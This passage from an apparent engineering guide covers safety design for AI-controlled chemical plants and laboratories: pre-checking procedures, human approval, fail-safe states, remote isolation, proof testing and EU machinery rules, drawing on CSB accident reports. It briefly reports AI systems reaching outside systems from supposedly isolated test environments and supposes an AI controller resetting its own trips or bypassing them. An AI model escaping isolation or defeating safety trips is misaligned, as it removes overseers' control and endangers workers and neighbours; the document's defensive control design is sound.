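Some remedies that suit human operators would not carry over to an AI agent. In a statement quoted by Chemical Processing, CSB chairman Steve Owens stressed giving critical tasks to experienced people and making control systems easy to understand. A confirmation message might have made the engineer look again. An AI agent can confirm its own command in milliseconds, so a useful confirmation has to come from separate logic that compares the command with the state of the furnace.

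In six minutes, an AI controller could have read the valves' positions every second and closed one of them long before the gas reached the flames. But it would have had to classify having both valves open as dangerous, and if it had wrongly recorded opening a different valve, it might have disregarded the reading. A fixed rule that closes one valve when both are open and the pilots are lit would cost less and be easier to check.

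An AI could also have repeated the error more quickly. All seven furnaces needed the same cleaning, and a program with a wrong tag in its template could repeat the mistake on the next furnace. A new engineer who makes a mistake on one furnace will probably never make it again.

### Checking the whole procedure beforehand

AI-run laboratories have a natural advantage here, because the planner writes its procedure down before anything moves. Software can then examine the full sequence.

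*Safe-SDL* describes six phases for each operation:

1. The planner submits a request, which the system logs along with the reasoning behind it.
2. The system locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current state.
3. A digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory, simulates the operation.
4. The system checks the simulation against the laboratory's limits.
5. If the checks pass, the equipment carries out the operation while sensors compare it with the prediction.
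6. The system confirms the result and releases the equipment.

The checks cover every moment of the simulation as well as its end. *Safe-SDL* writes each limit as a function c(x) that must not exceed zero, where x lists the temperatures, pressures, materials and progress of the procedure. On the pilot plant, the rule for switching to the back-up controller could be one of these limits:

c = T + 7m − 72

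Here T is the temperature and m is the mass of unreacted B. In the cold-feed plan, T is 20 °C, so c passes zero an hour and a half into the feed, when the vessel holds about 7.4 kg of B. Simulating the plan would reveal this before the real pump started.

But if the planner and the digital twin share a wrong figure for the heat of reaction, the plan will still pass the simulation. *Safe-SDL* recognises that new reactions need conservative assumptions until someone has measured them.

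The protocol also borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where the computer can completely undo an unfinished change. If a step fails, *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback". A plant can close a valve again, but it cannot take reacted B back out of the batch. For an irreversible step, the designer has to decide beforehand what the plant should do if the step stops halfway.

Yang and colleagues check an AI agent's experiment when it is compiled and again as it runs. A compiler turns the agent's description of the experiment into a graph of device operations, rejecting settings outside a device's range and steps in an impossible order. Just before each operation, a second check compares it with a live record of the laboratory. For example, a request to heat to 80 °C passes only if the heater is free, can safely reach that temperature and has a valid calibration.

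The later check matters in a plant that runs all night, because a simulation run at 6 p.m. may not match the state of the vessel at 2 a.m. However, a record of the laboratory's state can be wrong if a technician moves a bottle by hand and nobody enters the change.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish equipment that prevents an unsafe action itself from equipment that only raises an alarm and leaves the software to respond. Many centrifuges, for example, have interlocks that stop them from spinning with the lid open, whatever command the software sends. Manuals rarely make clear which kind a device is, so an assessor should find out for every device before relying on the software's checks.

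### What has run on real equipment

These systems have detailed designs but much less evidence that they work. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the software of Clio, a small automated battery laboratory in Michigan, and used it to measure how well lithium sulfate solutions conduct electricity. The system coordinated a pump, a valve and a measuring instrument at six concentrations, found the highest conductivity at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and gave results consistent with earlier studies. This shows that the software can carry out a procedure in the right order. The paper reports no trial with a dangerous request, a broken sensor or a false entry in the laboratory record.

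*Safe-SDL* draws on benchmarks and on systems that other groups built. Its best example is a timeline in which an AI planner issues a command to inject all of a catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts a temperature of 300 °C, and the system rejects the command. The planner then issues a command to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the system accepts. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention, but the dangerous temperature was only simulated, and the paper gives no measurements to compare with it.

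The paper also lists incidents in self-driving laboratories, including reactions that were run under AI-recommended conditions and produced more heat than the equipment could handle. These incidents are enough reason to take the hazard seriously, but the paper gives no dates, places or numbers, so we can't estimate how often it occurs.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2025 perspective in Nature Reviews Chemistry, compares such laboratories with self-driving cars. It discusses safeguards but does not test them.

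| Mechanism | On equipment | Proposed or illustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Putting device operations in the right order | One harmless experiment by Yang and colleagues | Use across many laboratories |
| Refusing an operation because of the live state | Part of the same software, with no reported fault test | Safe recovery from device faults and drifting sensors |
| Locking, simulating and testing each operation | Parts of it in other groups' systems, according to *Safe-SDL* | The full six-phase protocol, and the catalyst example |

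Researchers could easily design a convincing test in which they use harmless liquids, give the system a few hundred procedures with known faults, and count how many it stops. Until someone runs such a test, an assessor should give whole-procedure checks no credit in the risk calculation and treat them as a way to reduce demands on the protective functions.

### When human approval helps

For irreversible steps, the usual proposal is that a person approves the command. *Safe-SDL* points to Osprey, which requires a person to approve the complete plan before the system touches any hardware. Seeing the complete plan helps because a person who approves commands one by one could approve both halves of the cold-feed accident, eight hours apart.

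Approval is most useful when requests are rare, the approver has time to think, and the approver knows or can see something the AI doesn't. The first run of a new recipe is a good example, because a chemist may remember that a similar mixture once foamed over, and little is lost if the batch waits a day.

An approver adds least when nearly every request is safe. If the planner sends 32 requests a night and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the approver will see a dangerous request about once a month, after nearly a thousand safe ones. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant,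 and people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to click through them.

Neither result concerns AI control, and approving a chemical recipe is a different task from searching an image. As a rough guide, though, an approver who missed 30% of dangerous requests would reduce dangerous commands from one a year to about one every three years. The pilot plant's temperature trip reduces the danger by a factor of 100 and isn't affected by fatigue.

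The owner should therefore save the approver's attention for a few decisions, such as recipes outside the tested range and requests to override a permissive.

*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory move from continuous human monitoring to bounded autonomy after typically hundreds of successful operations without an incident. That is too few for a high-consequence step, since 300 successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 100. At that rate, a laboratory running three batches a day would have about ten failures a year.

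### What the approver needs to see

Osprey's plans include the dependencies between steps, the resources the steps need, and a safety assessment with a level of confidence. *Safe-SDL* argues that this information makes approval more than a formality. A count of the faulty plans that approvers had stopped would be better evidence for that claim.

An assessment written by the planner also has an obvious flaw. If the planner has misunderstood the state of the vessel, its summary will contain the same misunderstanding, and the approver will have no reason to object. On the pilot plant, the approver should be able to see:

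- Every difference between this recipe and the last approved one.
- The temperature and the amount of B from instruments that the AI cannot alter.
- Which figures for heat and pressure come from measurements and which are estimates.
- Whether the trip, the cooling and the relief system are in service.
- The last moment at which the batch can still stop safely.

At Monaca, a useful approval screen would have shown that opening the valve would connect a furnace with lit pilots to a tower full of flammable gas. An experienced operator could have refused within seconds. If the screen had shown only a request to open a valve, identified by its tag, the operator would probably have approved it.

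The approval must also act on the equipment, for example by closing a contact in the feed valve's circuit. If it only sets a value in the planner's software, the planner may be able to set that value itself. The approval should apply to one exact plan, so that the AI cannot change the recipe afterwards, and should expire if the batch doesn't start within a set time. The permissives still check the vessel when the step begins, which the person who approved the plan earlier could not do.

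Approvers also feel more pressure to agree when a refusal would do damage. If they are called at 2 a.m. and saying no would ruin the batch, most people will look for a reason to say yes. The sequence should therefore stop for approval at a point where the process can wait. The pilot plant's powder can sit in warm solvent until morning, provided someone has checked that the solution is stable, but a batch that already contains half its B may not keep that long.

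## Stopping and restarting with nobody on site

A process can wait until morning only if it is in a safe state. The designer has to define that state for each high-consequence step, and the plant has to be able to reach it after the AI controller, the network or the power fails.

### Why "power off" is sometimes wrong

Cutting the power makes a packing machine safe. It also makes a robot arm safe if a brake holds whatever the arm was carrying, but it does not stop a chemical reaction.

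Suppose the power fails halfway through the pilot plant's feed. A spring closes the feed valve, and the heater goes off. If the back-up switch has kept the amount of unreacted B low, the batch will stay below its boiling point even without cooling. But the switch relies on an estimate, which could be wrong. If the 90 kg batch contains 4 kg of unreacted B at 60 °C, that B can warm the batch by another 22 °C, past the solvent's boiling point of 80 °C. The cooling therefore has to work without mains power.

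The 4 kg of B releases 4,000 kJ. A litre of water absorbs 42 kJ as it warms by 10 °C, so about 95 litres would be enough. At its full 3 kW, the jacket needs about 22 minutes to remove the heat, as long as the B doesn't react faster than that. A 200-litre tank above the vessel could supply the water by gravity, through a valve that a spring opens when the power fails.

A battery should keep the stirrer turning during a power cut, because without stirring the jacket mainly cools the liquid near the wall. If the stirrer does stop, it must not restart by itself when the power returns, since it could mix in a settled layer of B all at once.

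| Step | Safe state | What must keep working until then | Valves without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated reaction | Feed shut, heater off, almost no unreacted B | Cooling and stirring | Feed closed, cooling open |
| Drying | Heater off, powder cool | Nitrogen flow | Nitrogen open |
| Filtering | No pressure in the filter | A vent to the outdoors | Nitrogen closed, vent open |

Closing a single emergency valve on the main nitrogen pipe would make the filter safe, but it would also cut off the dryer's nitrogen and could let air into a hot dryer full of solvent vapour. The dryer therefore needs its own supply. A large cylinder holds roughly ten cubic metres, enough for an hour at the dryer's normal flow.

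If messages from the AI controller stop, the control computer can't distinguish an AI failure from a network failure, but the response is the same for both. After a minute without a message, the computer should stop the feed and keep the cooling on. Freezing every setting would be a mistake, as Kletz's gearbox story showed.

Some materials cannot be kept safe without power. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, which stored organic peroxides that had to stay cold. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Urges Chemical Facilities to Strengthen Hurricane Preparedness Ahead of 2026 Season* (2026), the refrigeration and the backup power both failed. The peroxides decomposed and caught fire, and nearby residents had to evacuate. A second generator would not have helped if it had been flooded too. An unattended site should avoid storing such materials or keep only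 an amount it could tolerate losing entirely.

### Valves that close from a safe place

A broken pipe keeps draining the vessel that feeds it even after the process stops. Remote isolation means using controls in a safe place to close a valve between the vessel and the leak.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body that writes technical standards, divides emergency valves into four types. The CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024), a study of accidents at staffed plants with ordinary automation, explains them:

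| Type | How it closes | Where the controls are |
|---|---|---|
| A | By hand | At the equipment |
| B | By hand | At the valve, at least 25 feet from the possible leak |
| C | By power | Within reach of the valve |
| D | By power | At least 40 feet from the possible leak and outside the fire zone |

The CSB concluded that types A, B and C can't be relied on in a catastrophe, because people often can't reach them safely. When nobody is on site, they can't be used until someone arrives.

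What a valve does when it loses power depends on how it is driven. A valve with an electric motor normally stays where it is. In another common design, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it if the air is lost. A fusible link melts in a fire and releases the valve without any signal.

A 2020 conference paper by Pimenta and Martins, which the CSB cites, sets minimum criteria for such valves. The valves should close within five seconds, close if the electricity or air supply fails, and withstand a fire for at least 15 minutes.

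Closing valves automatically can be dangerous, because a valve that shuts at the wrong moment can raise the pressure in a process or prevent an orderly shutdown, according to API guidance. A remote valve can also open by mistake, as at Monaca. The AI controller could therefore have permission to close isolation valves where closing is safe, but never to reopen them.

Published thresholds for fitting these valves are too high for the pilot plant. Pimenta and Martins, for example, recommend the valves for vessels over 660 gallons, and the plant's 60 kg of solvent is only about 20 gallons. Their figure is for industry in general, where someone may be available to shut a small valve by hand. The designer of an unattended plant should consider what would happen if the whole contents leaked out before anyone came.

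### Three accidents in 2019

The CSB's study covers six American accidents in detail, and its recent safety video returns to three of them. None involved AI.

| Site | What nobody could shut off | How long it burned | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental Terminals Company (ITC), Deer Park, Texas | A tank of naphtha and butane, leaking through a failed pump | Three days | Over $150 million |
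| Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery | Large stocks of hydrocarbons beside a ruptured pipe elbow | The study gives no figure | $750 million |
| TPC Group, Port Neches, Texas | Butadiene feeding a distillation column, then further leaks after the first explosion | More than a month | About $600 million |

At Deer Park, the fire spread from one tank to 14 others. The study is inconsistent about how many of those had remote valves, but the leaking tank clearly had none.

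Three years earlier, the insurer FM Global had pointed out that the process units at Port Neches had no motorised emergency valves. It recommended better remote isolation, partly because releasing the pressure in some sections could take 10 to 12 hours.

In Philadelphia, the vapour ignited two minutes after the leak began. The CSB concluded that remote valves would have prevented the later explosions. That seems plausible only if the valves had closed almost at once. An on-call engineer who needed five minutes to wake up and log in would have been too late, so an unattended plant needs detectors that close the valves automatically.

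The CSB made three recommendations in the study. It asked API to state in its standards when remote isolation is mandatory, and asked two federal regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to require companies to evaluate the need for it. API published a revised standard in May 2026 that changed "should" to "shall" in several clauses. On 10 July, the board closed its recommendation to API as acceptably completed (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

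The other two recommendations appear to still be open. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists both as awaiting a response or a decision on a response, and no later change is evident. According to Processing Magazine, the CSB's director of recommendations called again in the video for federal rules.

Meanwhile, the EPA is moving towards lighter regulation. After the Philadelphia accident, the CSB recommended that the EPA make refineries with similar units study safer technology, and it later closed that recommendation. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that the EPA now proposes to require such studies only for new processes, which would exempt units already in operation, like the one in Philadelphia.

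### Replacing the people who noticed things

Operators do many useful things that no procedure lists. About 40 minutes into the Philadelphia release, a worker managed to manually start the pump for the water cannons that suppress toxic hydrogen fluoride, something nobody could have done at an empty site.

People also get killed doing such work. At the KMCO chemical plant in Texas in 2019, workers entered the area of an isobutylene leak and closed the valves by hand. This stopped the flow, but more than 10,000 pounds had already escaped. The vapor cloud exploded and killed one of the two operators inside it.

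For the pilot plant, the designer could replace people's informal work like this:

| What people did | Replacement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Smelled solvent | Vapour detectors near the floor | The vapour may not reach them, and each type detects only certain gases |
| Heard a bearing failing | Vibration sensors and microphones | A new recipe can change what normal running sounds like |
| Saw a drip | Cameras, liquid sensors in drains, weight sensors under vessels | A slow leak may be smaller than the weighing error |
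| Shut a valve | A spring-closed valve that the detectors trigger | It can stick, with nobody there to try another |
| Called for help | An automatic alarm to a staffed centre by two separate routes | It can't answer a fire crew's questions |
| Kept others away | Lights and sirens outside the door | People may ignore them |

A vapour detector can react later than a person standing beside the leak. Suppose it sounds an alarm at 10 grams per cubic metre, a fifth of the lowest concentration that can ignite. If the vapour mixes evenly through a 200-cubic-metre room, 2 kg of solvent has to evaporate before the alarm sounds. The air near the leak could ignite well before that, so the detectors belong beside the pump seals and joints most likely to leak.

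Detectors also need power during a blackout. A 2024 EPA rule requires backup power for release monitors from May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), but the agency is revising it. An unattended plant should have backup power regardless.

Adding alarms can make things worse for the people who receive them. In 2022, a vapour cloud ignited at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio and killed two employees. During the accident, control room operators received 3,712 alarms in twelve hours, or about one every 12 seconds, according to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board releases video on fatal BP-Husky refinery fire*. The board found that the flood of alarms contributed to delays and errors.

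A technician at home with a phone would struggle to handle a flood of alarms, so the plant should send only those that require a decision. Its protective functions should work even if nobody answers. An AI model could help by grouping the alarms and suggesting a cause, as long as it can't silence the original alarms.

### Who may restart the plant

Restarting can be more dangerous than staying stopped. In May 2000, a power failure shut down a large unit at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Twelve days later, during start-up, a pipe broke and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire. According to the CSB's summary of the British investigation, someone had fitted a pipe connection incorrectly and the pipework had too little support, and repeated starts and stops fatigued the metal until it failed. An AI controller that restarted after every trip would put the equipment through more of these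 cycles.

The AI controller should not clear its own trip. A trip means the process reached a state the controller didn't expect or didn't prevent. If the controller's model of the process is wrong, it will use the same wrong model to decide whether restarting is safe.

Repeated attempts also make a burst more likely. The earlier estimate of 1 burst in 10,000 years assumed one dangerous overfeed a year. If the AI made the same mistake 20 times in a year, resetting the trip each time, the same rough calculation would give a 1 in 500 chance of a burst that year.

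On the pilot plant, a restart after a trip could follow this procedure:

1. The trip holds the feed valve shut until someone turns a key at the plant. The controller has no electronic way to reset it.
2. A technician reads the trip's own record to see which limit the process passed, and when.
3. From outside the fence, the technician checks the temperature, pressure, oxygen level and amount of B on instruments the AI can't alter.
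4. Once entry is safe and the energy sources are locked off, the technician looks for leaks, blocked relief pipes, crust on the thermometers and damage to the stirrer.
5. A chemist decides whether the batch can continue or has to go to waste.
6. An engineer who understands the reaction identifies the cause and authorises the restart in writing. If the cause is unknown, the plant stays stopped.
7. After a search of the zone, the technician locks the gates and turns the key. The AI controller may then start an approved sequence, including the half-kilogram test feed if the sequence adds B.

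The engineer shouldn't be the person responsible for that night's production. The engineer also shouldn't authorise the restart from home based on the AI's summary, because a summary can't show whether a joint is dripping.

This procedure is too slow to use for every pause. If the condenser is a few degrees too warm for drying to begin, the sequence can wait and continue once the temperature falls, because this is an unmet permissive and not a fault. If false trips are ruining too many batches, adding sensors that vote is a better remedy than an automatic reset.

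### Is an empty site a safe site?

Removing people from the site greatly reduces the number an accident can kill immediately. But the owner may then store more material to reduce delivery visits. Replacing weekly deliveries with monthly ones roughly quadruples the largest stock. For explosives, the cube-root rule would then require about 1.6 times the separation distance.

A leak can also last longer. If solvent escapes at 100 grams a minute, a patrol every two hours finds it before more than 12 kg has escaped. If the plant is empty for ten hours and the detectors miss the leak, all 60 kg could be on the floor by morning.

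Neighbours also remain exposed. At Port Neches, three workers and at least five local residents reported minor injuries, and the explosions caused $153 million in damage outside the plant. Because of the Deer Park fire, officials told an entire city to stay indoors, and contamination closed seven miles of the Houston Ship Channel.

Rescuers may be in more danger than the operators were. In 2021, a freezer at a poultry plant in Georgia kept adding liquid nitrogen after it was full, because a bent tube had disabled its level control. The freezer used ordinary automation with a single point of failure. Two maintenance workers in the room suffocated. Four more employees died after going in during the response, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Releases Safety Video on Fatal 2021 Liquid Nitrogen Release* (2026). The room had no gas monitor to warn them.

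Offshore oil and gas companies have the longest experience of leaving hazardous plants unstaffed, though they do it with ordinary automation rather than AI. Many small platforms have no permanent crew, and people control them from another platform or from shore. Norway's Oseberg H, which started production in 2018, has no living quarters or helicopter deck, and its operator planned only one or two maintenance visits a year. On these platforms, hydraulic pressure typically holds open a safety valve deep in each well, and the valve closes if the pressure is lost.

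If a platform replaced its permanent crew of 20 with five people who each visited for ten hours a month, the time people spent on it would fall from about 175,000 person-hours a year to 600. Even if an hour of maintenance were ten times as dangerous as an average hour for the permanent crew, the total risk to people on the platform would fall by a factor of about 29.

The calculation leaves out the risk of travelling to the platform. In 2006, a helicopter carrying workers between gas platforms in Morecambe Bay, off north-west England, crashed into the sea and killed all seven people on board. Travel risk can remove much of the benefit of a design that needs frequent visits, so reliable equipment matters more on an unstaffed platform than on a staffed one.

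Offshore experience supports removing people from simple installations. It is weaker evidence for removing them from complicated ones, because most unstaffed platforms do little more than bring up oil or gas and send it elsewhere for processing. An AI-run chemical plant, by contrast, may change its recipe every night and have houses nearby.

At a plant like that, firefighters should know from the emergency plan that they may not need to go in. They can check the exchange box for the gate keys to see whether anyone is inside. If every personal key is in its place and the last search is still valid, the fire crew can close the road, cool the neighbouring tanks from a distance and let the building burn.

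## Testing the separation and judging it

A fire crew can safely leave a building to burn only if the gates, the keys and the search work as the designer claimed. Before the plant runs, someone with the power to reject the design has to check those claims. This assessor may be the owner's safety engineer, an insurer or a regulator, but shouldn't be anyone who designed the plant or is responsible for its output.

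### Claims that a test can disprove

The assessor should ask for each protection to be stated as a claim specific enough that a test could disprove it. "The reactor area is secure" is too vague to test, but a technician can test "Nobody can open a gate while the feed pump has power."

| Claim | Test | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot enter during a run | With the vessel empty and the power on, try every gate, then try to get over, under and around the fence | Technicians have cleared more jams than the gates have recorded openings |
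| The AI cannot move a trip point | From the AI's own account and computer, try to change, bypass and reset the trip, then read the setting on the trip itself | The setting differs from the signed copy, or someone has left the programming key in the lock |
| One lot cannot set off the next | Compare the material, packaging, weight and spacing on site with those in explosion trials | A lot is standing between the racks, or a supplier has changed the packaging |
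| The network has no other route out | Unplug the approved link and check whether the AI's computer can still reach an outside machine | An unlisted device appears on the network |
| The process reaches a safe state without power | Cut the mains during a run with water in place of the chemicals | A valve closes more slowly than last time, or a battery runs down sooner |

If nobody has tested a claim about a safeguard, the assessor should treat the claim as false and check whether the plant is still safe enough without that safeguard. If it isn't, the assessor can reject the design or accept a smaller version of it. For example, the pilot plant might start with 2 kg of B per batch instead of 20 kg. Even if all 2 kg reacted at once at 60 °C, the reaction would warm the batch by only about 12 °C, which is not enough to boil the solvent. The feed tank should then hold only 2 kg, and the heater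 still needs its own limit.

A network test that finds no extra link may have missed one, so the tester should first connect a second link on purpose and confirm that the test detects it. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that AI systems had reached outside systems from test environments the developers believed were isolated. A network diagram or a supplier's assurance is therefore not enough evidence of isolation.

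The claim about neighbouring lots is the hardest to test, because engineers can't set off an explosion in the finished plant. Instead, they explode one lot at a test range and see whether the next one goes off. They can run only a few such trials, and even if the next lot doesn't go off in any of three trials, the chance that it would could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The trials should use heavier lots or smaller gaps than the plant will allow, because success under those harsher conditions is much better evidence than three successes at the planned spacing.

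### Proof testing

A trip can fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing on a normal day. Its valve might have rusted open months ago. Engineers call this an undetected dangerous failure, and they look for it with a proof test, which makes the trip act on purpose. The average chance that the trip won't work when the plant needs it is roughly:

average failure probability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

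Suppose the pilot plant's temperature trip has 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 57 years. With tests every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that the trip has failed is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009. We divide by two because the chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to about 0.018 just before the next. With tests every three years, the average is about 0.026.

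The standards for protective functions define four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Average failure probability | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

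Testing every three years instead of every year therefore drops the trip from level 2 to level 1, although the equipment is the same. The average reaches 0.01 at an interval of 10,000 hours, or just under 14 months, so a yearly test that slips by two months is already too late for level 2. (A good failure probability isn't sufficient for a level. The standards also have requirements for redundant hardware and for how engineers develop the software.)

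The earlier estimate of one burst in 10,000 years assumed that the trip fails 1 time in 100. With tests every three years, the same calculation gives about one burst in 3,800 years.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every failure. Closing the feed valve interrupts production, so staff may be tempted to test only the thermometer and the relay. The last row below assumes that half of the trip's failures are in the valve.

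| What the owner tests | Average failure probability | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trip every three months | 0.002 | 2 |
| The whole trip every year | 0.009 | 2 |
| The whole trip every three years | 0.026 | 1 |
| The thermometer and relay every year, the valve only at a ten-year overhaul | 0.048 | 1 |

On the pilot plant, a technician could do the test between batches, with water in the feed line. The technician puts the trip's thermometer in a bath at 75 °C. Within ten seconds, the feed valve should close, the heater should lose power and the cooling bypass should open. If water still drips from the line, the valve leaks. A second bath at 50 °C tests the interlock that keeps B out of a cold vessel. The technician should do both tests before cleaning or greasing anything, because a valve that works only after greasing would have failed in a real emergency.

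Failure rates usually come from records of many similar devices, often used in cleaner conditions than a reactor that leaves a crust on its thermometers. At the assumed rate, the trip has about a 3.5% chance of failing in its first two years. If it fails that early, the owner should question the assumed rate as well as the device, and test more often until there is more evidence.

Staff can also disable a protective function by testing it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which used ordinary automation, an independent switch was supposed to stop a petrol tank from overfilling. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who installed and maintained the switch did not know what the padlock was for, so nobody had fitted it. In December 2005 the tank's gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed.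 The vapour exploded and injured 43 people. After every test, a second person should check that the protective function is back in its normal state.

### How separation erodes

A plant can pass every test on its first day and still lose its separation within a few years. The changes that cause this often seem reasonable to the people making them.

Technicians sometimes bypass a trip to repair a sensor without stopping the plant. Two hours of bypass a year adds only 0.0002 to the average failure probability. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for a week, that adds 168 ÷ 8,760, or 0.019, about twice the contribution from the trip's own failures. The total rises to 0.028, and the trip drops to level 1. A bypass switch with a timer that closes the feed valve after eight hours would prevent this. The AI controller should not be able to set a bypass, because bypassing a trip is an easy way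 to stop it from interrupting production.

Quantities can also grow gradually. If a store's stock rises by 2% a month, nobody may notice the monthly change, but the stock doubles in three years. By the cube-root rule, the separation distance should then be about 27% greater. Raising the written limit to match the stock hides the problem, and inspectors found that Accurate Energetic Systems had raised its limits without a documented basis. The assessor should compare the heaviest load on record with the limit in the original design.

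People also move into places that the designer assumed would be empty. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which used manual work and ordinary automation, killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers the company had placed close to the unit for maintenance work nearby. At the pilot plant, a contractor might park a cabin 30 feet from the reactor. For the earlier estimate of 10.5 pounds of TNT, that distance is about K14, but the people inside need K24.

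Temporary network links are harder to see. A supplier may install a mobile modem to help with commissioning and leave it in case of faults. Each temporary link needs an owner and a removal date. On that date, someone should remove the hardware rather than just disable the link, because someone can turn a disabled link back on.

Some safeguards are missing from one mode of operation from the start. At Monaca, for example, Shell had not set up backflow control for use during coke removal. The assessor should therefore repeat the tests for start-up, cleaning and maintenance. Unannounced visits also help, preferably at night if the plant runs by itself then.

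### Changes that reopen the assessment

An AI-run plant can change even when its equipment stays the same. The owner should therefore reopen the assessment whenever the model is updated, the AI gains access to a new tool or it generates a new recipe, though the whole assessment need not be repeated each time.

A model update doesn't change the walls or the trip, but it makes any evidence about the controller's behaviour out of date. If the risk estimate assumes one dangerous command a year because the old version gave fewer than that, the assumption no longer has any support. An owner who uses a model over the internet may not know when it changes. The contract should lock the model version and require notice before a new one replaces it.

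New tool access changes the worst command the controller can give. If the planner gains control of a mobile robot, the assessor has to repeat the ranking for every step the robot can reach. If it gains access to a new software service, the assessor has to test the network again, because the service may have connections of its own.

A new recipe outside the approved range needs its own heat and pressure measurements. The assessor should compare these with the relief system and the trip point as well as the wall.

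Owners may object that suppliers update models too often for this to be practical. The objection is strong if the design relies on the AI behaving well. At three batches a day and one update a month, each version runs about 90 batches. Even if all 90 go perfectly, the plant can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 30 batches goes wrong. The plant would never collect enough evidence about one version before the next arrived.

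If the separation works whatever the controller does, updating the controller requires much less reassessment. The assessor confirms that the new version has the same permissions and tools and repeats the test of the trip point from its account, but doesn't need to redo the blast calculations. An owner who wants frequent updates therefore has a commercial reason to prefer engineered controls.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

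The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers machines with a powered drive and at least one moving part, such as the pilot plant's packing machine. Pressure vessels and stores of explosives come mainly under other laws. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as one that sells machines.

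The strictest assessment route applies to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and to similar systems built into a machine. The manufacturer cannot approve these itself and must use a notified body, an outside organisation designated to assess products. The notified body can examine the design of a type of machine, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine, which would suit a one-off plant.

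The manufacturer of a conventional safety controller can assess it without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. The pilot plant's simple trip would thus be easier to approve than a learned one, as well as easier to test.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less certain whether it covers one that its developer trained once and then froze. A manufacturer should settle this with a notified body before building anything around a frozen model.

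An AI controller that only runs the process, with no safety function, is not on the strict list. A machine could therefore have an AI choosing its every movement without any outside assessment of that AI. The general safety requirements still apply, and several match the claims an assessor would want to test:

| Claim | Related requirement |
|---|---|
| People cannot enter during a run | The operator can make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning first |
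| The AI cannot move a trip point | The manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning |
| Outside connections are safe | Connecting another device must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must record interventions in its software |
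| The owner can test the safety functions | The manufacturer designs the machine so that users can test them, and supplies any special equipment they need |

The warning is a weak substitute in an unattended plant, for the same reason as the warning light at an explosives site. A self-evolving control system must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, which would help an assessor see what has changed since the last visit.

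The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may cover the equipment in some self-driving laboratories, but equipment that runs every night for years would be hard to classify as temporary.

A certificate may also cover less than a buyer expects. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, explains that when a learned safety system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system. If a robot cell has a certified camera system, the assessor still has to check the stopping distance, the fence and the robot's tools.

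### When a change makes the owner a manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, unless they are a private user changing their own machine. The modification can be digital, so a software update could count. To qualify, the manufacturer must not have planned the modification, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

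This test is too narrow to serve as a plant's own rule for reopening an assessment. Nobody can tell whether a recipe needs a stronger vessel until someone has assessed the recipe. A supplier can also keep model updates from being substantial modifications by planning them in advance, but its original risk assessment then has to cover the foreseeable hazards of those updates.

### Standards that are not ready

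The first harmonised standards for AI and security under the Regulation are late. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026, draft minutes from April), the standards bodies aimed to publish EN 50742 in October 2026, which would leave manufacturers about three months. That standard covers protecting machines against corruption of their software and data. Where the standards don't cover a machine's digital elements, a manufacturer that could normally assess its own product may need a notified body to assess it.

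Industry groups asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that companies would have to comply twice, once with the Machinery Regulation and again with the EU's later Cyber Resilience Act. Another proposal would have postponed outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after the EU completed its guidance on them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays. In April the European Commission did not expect to delay the security rules.

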